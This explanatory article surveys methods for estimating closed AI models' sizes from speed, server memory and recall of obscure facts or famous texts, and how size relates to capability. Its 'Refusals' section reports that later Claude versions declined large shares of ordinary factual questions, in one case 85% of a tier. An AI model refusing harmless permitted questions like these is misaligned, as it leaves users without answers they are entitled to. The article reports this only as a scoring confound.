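In drafting, also called speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct guess saves a full read of the main model. According to Epoch AI, the best systems write about three times as fast this way, and most large providers probably use drafting. With a threefold speedup, the 60 tokens per second in the earlier example would need only 20 reads per second, and the upper bound would rise from 447 to 1,340 gigabytes.

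Waiting and inefficiency have the opposite effect. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips achieved only 30% of their stated bandwidth and that each step took an extra 5 milliseconds.

Kimi K3 shows how much these corrections matter, because outsiders measured its speed before Moonshot AI released the weights. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed 62 tokens per second and estimated 50 billion active parameters, which matches the 2.8 trillion total parameters multiplied by the share of experts in use (16 of 896). Moonshot's model card later gave 104 billion. The multiplication leaves out the layers and shared experts that every token passes through.

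An estimate from speed would have been much worse. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips, so suppose it used a rack of 72 GB200s, with a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. Here is what 62 tokens per second implies at half a byte per parameter:

| Assumptions | Data read per step | Implied parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full bandwidth, no delay | 9.3 terabytes | 18.6 trillion |
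| 30% of bandwidth, 5-millisecond delay | 1.9 terabytes | 3.8 trillion |
| The same, with drafting that triples the speed | 7.5 terabytes | 15 trillion |

The uncorrected figure is nearly 180 times the true active count and more than six times the total. Epoch AI's corrections bring it within 40% of the total, and the users' caches could explain some of the remaining gap. But this result depends on the assumption that Moonshot did not use drafting. K3 has no built-in component for predicting several tokens at once, though Moonshot could have added a separate small model. It could also have used different chips.

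### Designing a model to fit a server

A model's size can also be estimated from the memory of the servers on which its developer plans to run it. A group of chips with very fast links can work almost like one large chip. If a model is too big for the group's memory, the chips must send data over a slower network, which makes the model slower and each token more expensive. This also slows reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write huge numbers of practice answers. A developer therefore has a reason to choose a total parameter count that fits in that memory.

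The model can't fill all the memory, because the caches need space too. A common rule of thumb leaves half for them. This gives the following ceilings for efficient inference:

| Server | Memory | Parameters at 8 bits | Parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H100s | 0.64 terabytes | 0.3 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
| 8 Nvidia H200s | 1.1 terabytes | 0.6 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 64 Amazon Trainium 2s | 6 terabytes | 3 trillion | 6 trillion |
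| 72 Nvidia GB200s | 13.4 terabytes | 6.7 trillion | 13.4 trillion |
| 72 Nvidia GB300s | 20.7 terabytes | 10 trillion | 21 trillion |

Larger servers became available to several developers at the same time, so the argument explains why they might move to bigger models at about the same time. *Grok 4.5 launch the accuracy trade-off nobody headlined* reports that Grok 4.5 is three times bigger than its predecessor but can handle only 500,000 tokens of text at once, down from 1 million. The argument may also help to explain this drop, because bigger weights leave less room for caches. However, the company has not given this reason, and it may simply have wanted to limit costs.

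In 2025, one forecast based on server memory put Grok 4 at 1 to 2 trillion total parameters, assuming that xAI served it on machines like the eight-chip H200 server. That November, Musk gave a figure of 3 trillion, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *Fireside Chat Elon Musk at Ron Baron's 32nd Baron Investment Conference*. If he meant total parameters, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Even at four bits each, 3 trillion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, which is more than an H200 server's total memory, so xAI would have had to either accept the inefficiency of spreading the model across several servers or use different hardware.

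For Kimi K3, an estimate based on hardware would instead have been too high. At four bits per parameter, its weights fill only about a tenth of a GB200 rack's memory. A forecaster who expected Moonshot to use half the memory would have predicted 13 trillion parameters. A developer may lack the compute to train a model that big, or may want one that customers can run on smaller machines.

Server memory is therefore more useful for working out which sizes would be practical than for identifying a model's actual size. For Claude Opus, which Anthropic can run on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, the limit is 3 trillion parameters at eight bits each and 6 trillion at four. Musk's figure of 5 trillion would fit at four bits, and the 1.5 trillion suggested by Cursor would fit at either precision. The rumoured 10 trillion for GPT-6 would almost exactly fill half of a GB300 rack at eight bits. This makes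 the figure technically plausible, but someone could have invented it using the same calculation.

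## Estimating size from what a model remembers

A language model can calculate 17 × 23 without having seen the answer, but it has to guess the founding year of a small town in Maine unless it stored that year during training. Storing facts uses up parameters, so the number of obscure facts that a closed model recalls is a clue to its size. This clue doesn't depend on the developer's prices or chips.

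### Bits per parameter

A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer. If a town's plausible founding years span about five centuries, picking out the right one takes about 9 bits, since nine yes-or-no answers can separate 512 possibilities. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites one experiment in which models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter and another that found about 3.6, so a rough range is 2 to 4. This sets a minimum size:

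**parameters ≥ bits of facts stored ÷ bits per parameter**

A model that knew a billion founding years would hold 9 billion bits. It would need at least 2.25 billion parameters if each stored 4 bits, or 4.5 billion if each stored 2 bits. Its real size would be larger, because a model also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning.

No one can ask a model a billion questions, and the answers to a test of 1,400 would fit in a few thousand parameters, so the formula alone can't tell one modern model from another. A practical test has to treat its questions as a sample. It relies on larger models retaining facts that appear only a few times in the training text, whereas even small models learn facts that appear many times.

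Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured this pattern with academic references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked the answers automatically. For 16 dense models from four families, the model's size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Within a single family, they explained 74% to 94%. The 60% figure is the relevant one for estimating a closed model's size, because a forecaster has to compare that model with models from other developers.

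Models of the same size can recall different amounts because developers train them on different texts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained models on anonymised text. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 34.7% of the questions in a standard test of factual recall, while one trained on anonymised text answered 3.9%. Even a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way recalled less than an ordinary model with 135 million, so an estimate based on recall would have been more than 20 times too low. Replacing obscure web pages with code or synthetic exercises would also lower the estimate of a model's size.

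### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, released a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes in April 2026. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li sorted them using six reference models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the tier of the reference model that answered it correctly when the next weaker one failed, and the top tier holds questions that all six got wrong.

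| Tier | Reference model | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | The composer of the Enigma Variations |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | The research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | The founding year of Eliot, Maine |
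| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | The research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt |
| 7 | None | The country that contains Tadekho Hill |

Most of the hard questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from computer science publication records. Li left out anything a model could derive by rule, such as the systematic name of a chemical. Questions about a researcher require both the person's field and a piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author, because a model could often guess the field. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, grades the answers.

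In the revised version of the test, a model's score in each tier is the share of questions it gets right, with half credit for some incomplete answers. The overall score is the average of the seven tiers. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, with sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

**score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(size in billions)**

Every tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, the forecaster turns the formula around:

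**size in billions = 10^((score − 0.242) ÷ 0.159)**

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, and 10^3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

Small changes in the score have large effects on the size estimate. One more percentage point, or about 13 more correct answers, raises the estimate by 16%, and an increase of 4.8 points doubles it.

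### Testing the line on models of known size

Li tested the line by removing one open model at a time, refitting the line to the others and estimating the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate, or 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

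These figures are somewhat flattering, because Li left some open models out of the fit. They refused too many questions, or post-training had damaged their recall. A forecaster can't know whether a closed model has the same problem. The full results include some very large misses:

| Model | Actual size | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 25 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 642 billion |
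| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning first | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answering directly | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answering directly | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Hermes 3 405B | 405 billion | 22 billion |

The two estimates for V4-Pro differ by a factor of 12, although the weights are the same. Reasoning before answering can help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but the effect is usually much smaller. Across 30 models that Li tested both ways, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, enough to raise a size estimate by about 40%.

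If both DeepSeek models had been closed and had answered directly, a forecaster would have concluded that Flash was eight times as big as Pro, when it is less than a fifth as big.

Recall is more closely related to a model's total parameter count than to its active count. For 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that a line fitted to total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall scores (R² = 0.67), compared with 41% for active parameters. The likely reason is that a model spreads facts across all its experts, including those not used for a given token. This makes recall a useful complement to speed and price, which often can't distinguish the two counts.

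The advantage of the total count may be smaller than it appears from these numbers, because most models in the April version had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R² whatever the true relationship is. In that version, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

### The GPT-5.5 estimate

The April version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on social media. In May 2026, two outside researchers who had checked the data and code reported two problems.

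One was in the scoring. At that time, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. According to the paper, negative tier scores would stand, but the code replaced them with zero. If a small model got 5% of a hard tier right and 85% wrong, and declined to answer the rest, its score for the tier would be −80%. Replacing that score with zero would raise the model's average over the seven tiers by 11 points.

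Small models guess wrongly more often than large ones, so this floor at zero raised their scores the most and made the line flatter. Li later recalculated the effect with revised data and found that a tenfold increase in size adds 16.5 points with the floor and 29.5 without it. If a closed model scores 10 points above what the line predicts for a 1-trillion-parameter model, its estimated size is 4 trillion parameters on the flatter line and 2.2 trillion on the steeper one.

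The other problem was the questions, 131 of which the two researchers judged ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. For example, a question about the founding of Putnam could refer to a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. A model that knew the year for one could still lose a point.

With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Removing the floor had a far larger effect than correcting the questions, and on its own lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion. The critics took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices, and didn't present 1.5 trillion as the true size.

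In the revision, Li credited the critics and dropped the penalty for wrong answers. Scores can then never fall below zero, so the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 questions. These changes gave the current estimate of 4.7 trillion, which is half the original figure but three times the critics'. The revision also reports what other scoring rules would have given:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² | Interval factor | GPT-5.5 estimate |
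|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No effect | 0.910 | 3.2 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.25 points | Yes | 0.936 | 2.6 | 4.1 trillion |
| 0.25 points | No | 0.931 | 2.7 | 3.0 trillion |
| 1 point | Yes | 0.934 | 2.7 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 point | No | 0.830 | 5.4 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 points | Yes | 0.920 | 3.0 | 4.4 trillion |
| 2 points | No | 0.723 | 9.9 | 0.97 trillion |

The last row is easy to discount because its line fits the open models badly, but fit doesn't show which of the other rows is right. A quarter-point penalty without a floor gives 3.0 trillion parameters and fits slightly better than no penalty, which gives 4.7 trillion. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust. That sensibly guards against tuning the test towards a desired answer, but it doesn't make 4.7 trillion more likely to be right than 3.0 trillion.

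Scoring also explains only part of the change between versions. With no penalty, the April data would have given 7.6 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, compared with 4.7 trillion in the revision. Removing the 89 questions changed the leading models' estimates by less than 5%, according to Li, so the choice of open models for the fit probably mattered more.

### Beyond the largest open models

GPT-5.5 scored higher than every open model in the test. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning, reached 77.3%. The largest models used to fit the line are V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the Kimi K2 models, with about 1 trillion. An estimate of 4.7 trillion extends the line to almost three times the size of V4-Pro. Li warns that the true uncertainty in this range is wider than the factor of 3.2.

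The line may also bend. GPT-5.5 answered at least 95% of the questions in each of the first five tiers, so a bigger model could gain almost nothing there. Almost any further gain would have to come from tiers 6 and 7, where GPT-5.5 scored 67% and 20%. Open models provide little guidance about those two tiers because most of them got few of the questions right.

Tier 6 has another flaw. It contains questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, so Gemini scored 94% on them. Its overall score would imply 7.3 trillion parameters. Li therefore gives no official estimate for the Gemini 3 models.

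Larger open models can test the line. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and isn't in the calibration set. According to the formula, it should score about 79%. A much lower score would suggest that the line rises too steeply at the top, and that closed models with high scores are bigger than estimated.

### Refusals

A model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. This has a large effect on the estimates for Anthropic's models:

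| Model, answering directly | Score | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 0.89 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 0.54 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion |

Taken literally, the estimates would mean that Opus lost more than 80% of its parameters between versions 4.6 and 4.8. Li attributes the drop to refusals, which became much more frequent in the later versions. Claude Sonnet shows the same effect. In tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Their overall scores were 72.6% and 51.1%, which the formula converts to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters.

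Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that the newer models still know the answers, so some of the difference could be real. For a model that refuses often, the estimate is best treated as a lower bound. The price comparison in the previous section gave 4.7 trillion parameters for Opus 4.8, about 20 times the recall estimate. Neither figure is reliable, but refusals are a clear reason to think the recall estimate is too low.

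Penalising wrong answers partly corrects for refusals, because it lowers the scores of models that guess. With a penalty of two points and a floor, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. The choice of scoring can therefore change which company's model appears larger.

The revision also weakens the support for Musk's implied figure of 5 trillion parameters for Opus. In the April version, Pine AI estimated 5.3 trillion for Opus 4.6, which seemed to match Musk's figure. The revised estimate is 1.6 trillion with reasoning, close to the 1.5 trillion that Cursor's comparison suggested. Its interval runs from 0.5 to 5.1 trillion, which just includes Musk's figure, and refusals could have lowered the estimate.

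### Checks against stated sizes

Grok allows a better test because its developer has disclosed sizes. Li estimates that Grok 4.20 has 0.69 trillion parameters, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.2 trillion. Musk gave a figure of 0.5 trillion, which gentic.news also reported. If he meant total parameters, the estimate is 38% too high, which is a good result for a method with such wide intervals.

The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion parameters, about a third below the 3 trillion that Musk gave for their shared base. The test also correctly shows that Grok 4.20 is much smaller than Grok 4, but it puts the difference at threefold instead of sixfold.

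The result for GPT-4 is worse. Its score of 68.6% converts to 0.62 trillion parameters, about a third of the leaked 1.8 trillion, though the leaked figure is just within the prediction interval. GPT-4 is an older model, and by the leaked account OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens, less than half as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Many obscure facts may have appeared too rarely in its training data for it to retain them.

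### Predicting the next word of famous texts

Nikolić, in May 2026, took a different approach to memory. Instead of looking for facts that only large models know, the method uses texts that every large model has probably seen many times, and measures how exactly the model remembers them. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and four obscure ones for comparison.
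2. Choose random fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, and ask the model for the next word. Each fragment goes into five different prompts, and one correct answer is enough.
3. Record the accuracy for each famous text and length, both as it stands and after subtracting the accuracy on the obscure texts. This produces 444 numbers per model.
4. Combine them into the single index that best separates the models from one another.
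5. Fit a curve between that index and the sizes of 19 dense open-weight models.

A full test takes 123,000 queries per model. The curve had an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. These estimates were more accurate than Li's, but the set of models was smaller and easier, with only dense models of 8 to 405 billion parameters.

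The method depends on developers training their models on the famous texts to a similar extent. Training data is secret, so Nikolić checked whether the same texts were easy for different models to predict. Rankings of the 37 famous texts by how easily each model predicted them had an average correlation of 0.91 between models, where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. This supports the assumption, although some texts may be easier to predict for any model that has seen them.

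Nikolić gives only a lower bound for the size of a mixture-of-experts model, because such a model doesn't fit a curve based on dense models. The bound is the larger of two estimates. The first is half the size given by the curve. The second comes from comparing how well the model and each dense model remember each text. Two models that remember equally well would each do better on about half the texts, so if the tested model does better on more of them than chance would explain, its total size is probably at least that of the dense model.

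Nikolić reports that the lower bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the test, ranging from 11% to 86% of the listed size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro and Kimi K2.5 both have 1 trillion parameters, but the bound was 111 billion for the first and 405 billion for the second. Because the ratio varies this much, no standard multiplier can turn a bound into an estimate.

The tightest lower bound may be wrong. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22, and gives it a lower bound of 151 billion. But that model is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters because its experts share some layers. With the correct size, the bound is 7% too high. The method still worked for 15 of the 16 models, but its bounds aren't guaranteed to hold.

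Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound, at 433 billion parameters. The bound was 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 111 billion for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1. The comparison with dense models can't produce a bound above 405 billion, because Nikolić had no larger dense model to compare with. This may explain why the bounds for Opus and Sonnet are so close.

Nikolić also suggests that OpenAI has stopped making its models bigger, since GPT-5.4 has the same lower bound as GPT-4.1. The evidence doesn't support this, because a lower bound doesn't limit how big a model can be. MiMo-V2-Pro also had a bound of 111 billion parameters, but it is nine times that size.

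### Ranking models by recall

Both memory tests rank a developer's models by size in the order their names suggest. They place Opus 4.6 above Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4 above its mini and nano versions. Neither test used this order as an input. Developers haven't published these sizes, but the mini and nano names and their lower prices make the order very likely.

Comparisons between companies are much less secure. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the two methods give opposite results:

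| Model, answering directly | Estimate from obscure facts | Estimate from famous texts | Lower bound from famous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 572 billion | 405 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 122 billion | 111 billion |

Refusals explain the low estimate for Sonnet 4, but GPT-4.1's result is harder to explain. Nikolić acknowledges that training a model not to recite texts would lower its score on famous ones, but OpenAI has not said whether it did this. A curve built from dense models could also underestimate the size of a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

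Estimates of how a company's model changed in size between versions can conflict. Li's formula gives 78 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 28 billion for Haiku 4.5, while Nikolić found that the lower bound rose from 35 to 49 billion. Changes in how often a model refuses to answer can hide growth or make the model seem to have shrunk, so a forecaster should check the refusal rate before concluding anything from a change in score.

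The methods sometimes agree, as they do for GPT-4o. Its score on obscure facts converts to an estimate of 390 billion parameters, and the test on famous texts gives a lower bound of 111 billion. Erdil estimated 200 billion from speed and price, with a plausible range of 100 to 400 billion. Because the three methods rely on largely different assumptions, together they make a size between 100 and 400 billion more credible than any one of them would alone.

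For the largest models, even a result that matched a rumour exactly would only weakly confirm it. Suppose GPT-6 Astra took Li's test and scored 87.8%, which corresponds to 10 trillion parameters. The 90% prediction interval would be 3.1 to 32 trillion. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model with 10 trillion parameters would be about 13 times as likely to get that score as one with 2 trillion, but only 1.6 times as likely as one with 5 trillion. Someone who initially considered 5 and 10 trillion equally likely would end up 62% sure of 10 trillion, before allowing for refusals or for the lack of open models near that size.

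## Judging capability from size

For a few years around 2020, a model's parameter count was a good guide to its capability. Developers then changed how they trained models, and parameter count now predicts some abilities far better than others.

### The scaling laws

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. At a loss of 2.0, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%.

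Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as size grew. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They also concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a bigger model. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be 29 times as big but need only 3.5 times as much data.

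*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why that advice is consistent with loss falling faster with extra data than with extra parameters in the same experiments. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

Developers followed the advice. They trained GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and several rivals, which ranged from 175 to 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each. Because the amount of data hardly varied, bigger models nearly always used more training compute, and outsiders could judge a model's capability largely from its parameter count.

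Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The two studies disagreed partly because of the learning rate, a training setting that should fall over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they could have been.

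The 2022 study summarised its results in a formula, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens:

**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third for having too little data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points and got E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

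Here is what those values give for Gopher and for Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to test the new advice:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size and used about the same training compute, yet its predicted loss is lower. It also did better on real tests. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

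Later work has corrected the details but kept the main result. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula as first published implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's own advice. The fitting program had stopped too early, and fixing this brought the ratio back to about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%. They reran the fit with three versions of the counts and got roughly 20 each time.

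### What more parameters still buy

Recall of obscure facts is the clearest benefit of size, as Li's test showed. Other ways of improving a model improve this recall much less. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer, mostly scored only about one point higher than the ordinary versions. Reasoning before answering helped most with questions of medium difficulty and not at all with the most obscure ones.

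People who still value size also argue that a larger pretrained model gives post-training more abilities to build on. Reinforcement learning works only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds, and a stronger starting model sometimes succeeds at more tasks. Erdil similarly argues that extra reasoning may help a large model more, because a small model may do well with limited reasoning but lose track of a long problem or lack the pattern recognition that a hard one requires.

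These arguments are plausible and compatible with the rest of this section. They imply that a developer who makes a model bigger and changes nothing else will usually get a better one. But forecasters nearly always compare models that differ in many other ways too.

### More tokens, fewer active parameters

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. This ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which gives a developer with many users a reason to train a smaller model for longer.

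By the formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would need about 3.65 trillion training tokens to match the predicted loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Training the smaller model would take 30% more compute, but generating each token for users would take about half as much. An outsider who knew only the two sizes would wrongly expect Chinchilla to be better.

Developers have gone much further than this:

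| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 (leaked figures) | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 46 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | 3,000 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

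MiniMax-M2 uses about one-eighteenth as many parameters per token as GPT-3, but its pretraining used five times as much compute. The ratios of tokens to active parameters for the last three models look extreme partly because these are mixture-of-experts models, for which the best ratio is probably well above 20.

Sparsity also means that two models with the same headline size can be very different. Take two models with 1 trillion total parameters, one with 32 billion active and the other with 150 billion, and suppose that both developers use 30 trillion tokens:

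| | 32 billion active | 150 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Predicted loss, using active parameters | 1.949 | 1.904 |
| Predicted loss, using total parameters | 1.874 | 1.874 |

The second model takes 4.7 times as much compute to train. The formula can't predict exactly how much better it would be, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to dense models and to runs of at most 500 billion tokens. The true losses probably lie between the two rows. The two models might score about the same on a test of obscure facts, which depends mainly on total parameters. The second would do better on difficult reasoning, unless the first developer used the compute it saved for more tokens or more post-training.

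### The densing law

Better data and training methods also let developers get more out of each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast this happens. They defined a model's capability density as follows:

**density = size of a reference model with the same scores ÷ actual size**

If a 7-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 28-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 4. The researchers worked out the reference sizes in two steps:

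1. They trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts loss on test answers from size and training tokens.
2. They used well-trained open models to fit a second curve, which converts that loss into a benchmark score.

Reading both curves in reverse converts any score into a reference size. The researchers did this for 29 open models, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding, and found that the highest density achieved so far doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 51 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the smallest model with a given ability shrinks by a factor of about 11 every year.

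There are good reasons to distrust the exact rate. Xiao and colleagues warn that it depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. The largest reference model had under a billion parameters, so the comparison with models hundreds of times bigger relies on the curves staying accurate far outside the range of the training runs. The calculation also assumes that the reference model saw 1 trillion tokens, so a small model trained on 15 trillion gets a high density partly from the extra data, which takes more compute and isn't an improvement in method. The benchmarks had been public for years, so their questions could have leaked into newer training data.

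The law also describes record-setting models, and a typical new model may fall well short of them. Some of the researchers work at ModelBest, a company that builds small models, and their leading example is its own MiniCPM. That model has 2.4 billion parameters and matched Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion and was released four months earlier. The team had an interest in finding that small models improve quickly, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

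### Reasoning improves at a fixed size, recall doesn't

Li tested whether the densing law applies to knowledge, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A regression separated the effects of model size and release date on recall scores. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, as the law predicts, scores at a fixed model size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The estimated rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, which is consistent with no rise.

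Li then repeated the analysis with scores that developers had published for four standard benchmarks:

| Test | Models | Variance explained by size | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

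At a fixed model size, scores rise faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a model with 33 billion parameters would score about 24 points higher than one of the same size from a year earlier. That rate can't last, since scores are capped at 100%, but while it holds, a parameter count without a date is a poor guide to how well a model handles science questions.

The 52% figure could be low partly because developers rarely publish GPQA scores for tiny models, and a narrower range of sizes makes size look less important. This can't be the whole explanation, because size explained 90% of the variance in Li's own recall test for the same 30 models.

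The two outside researchers who found the scoring flaws in Li's April version also tested whether this result held up. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the floor at zero, and left out the reference models. In every test, the gain in recall stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They objected only to the claim that Li had falsified the densing law, because its inventors never meant it to cover the recall of rare facts. That objection seems right. Both findings can be true, and a forecaster can use them together to decide which abilities to infer from size.

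### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A developer can also raise a model's scores without changing its parameter count, by training it with more reinforcement learning or letting it reason longer before it answers. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how much compute each approach needs.

Ord began with charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord extended the reinforcement learning trend and estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. A later chart for o3, the next model, supported this estimate, as a 10,000-fold increase took the score from about 26% to 88%.

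Ord's rule of thumb is that increasing reinforcement learning tenfold improves a model's performance about as much as tripling its reasoning. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. Earlier research suggested that matching the gain from such a step would take about 1,000 times as much reasoning or, by Ord's rule, a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning despite this inefficiency because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached this point. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning would soon stop delivering gains for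 little extra compute, and that progress would probably be slower than many people expected.

The estimate is based on limited evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the ratios from the spacing. Both sets of training curves also come from the same developer and the same kind of mathematics test. Better training methods could also change the exchange rate.

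Later scores are partial evidence against the forecast of slower progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models gained about 0.8 points a month between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 1.25 points a month from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These gains don't refute Ord's exchange rate, because they may have come from bigger pretraining runs or longer reasoning. But overall progress didn't slow in those ten months, despite the use of a compute-intensive training method.

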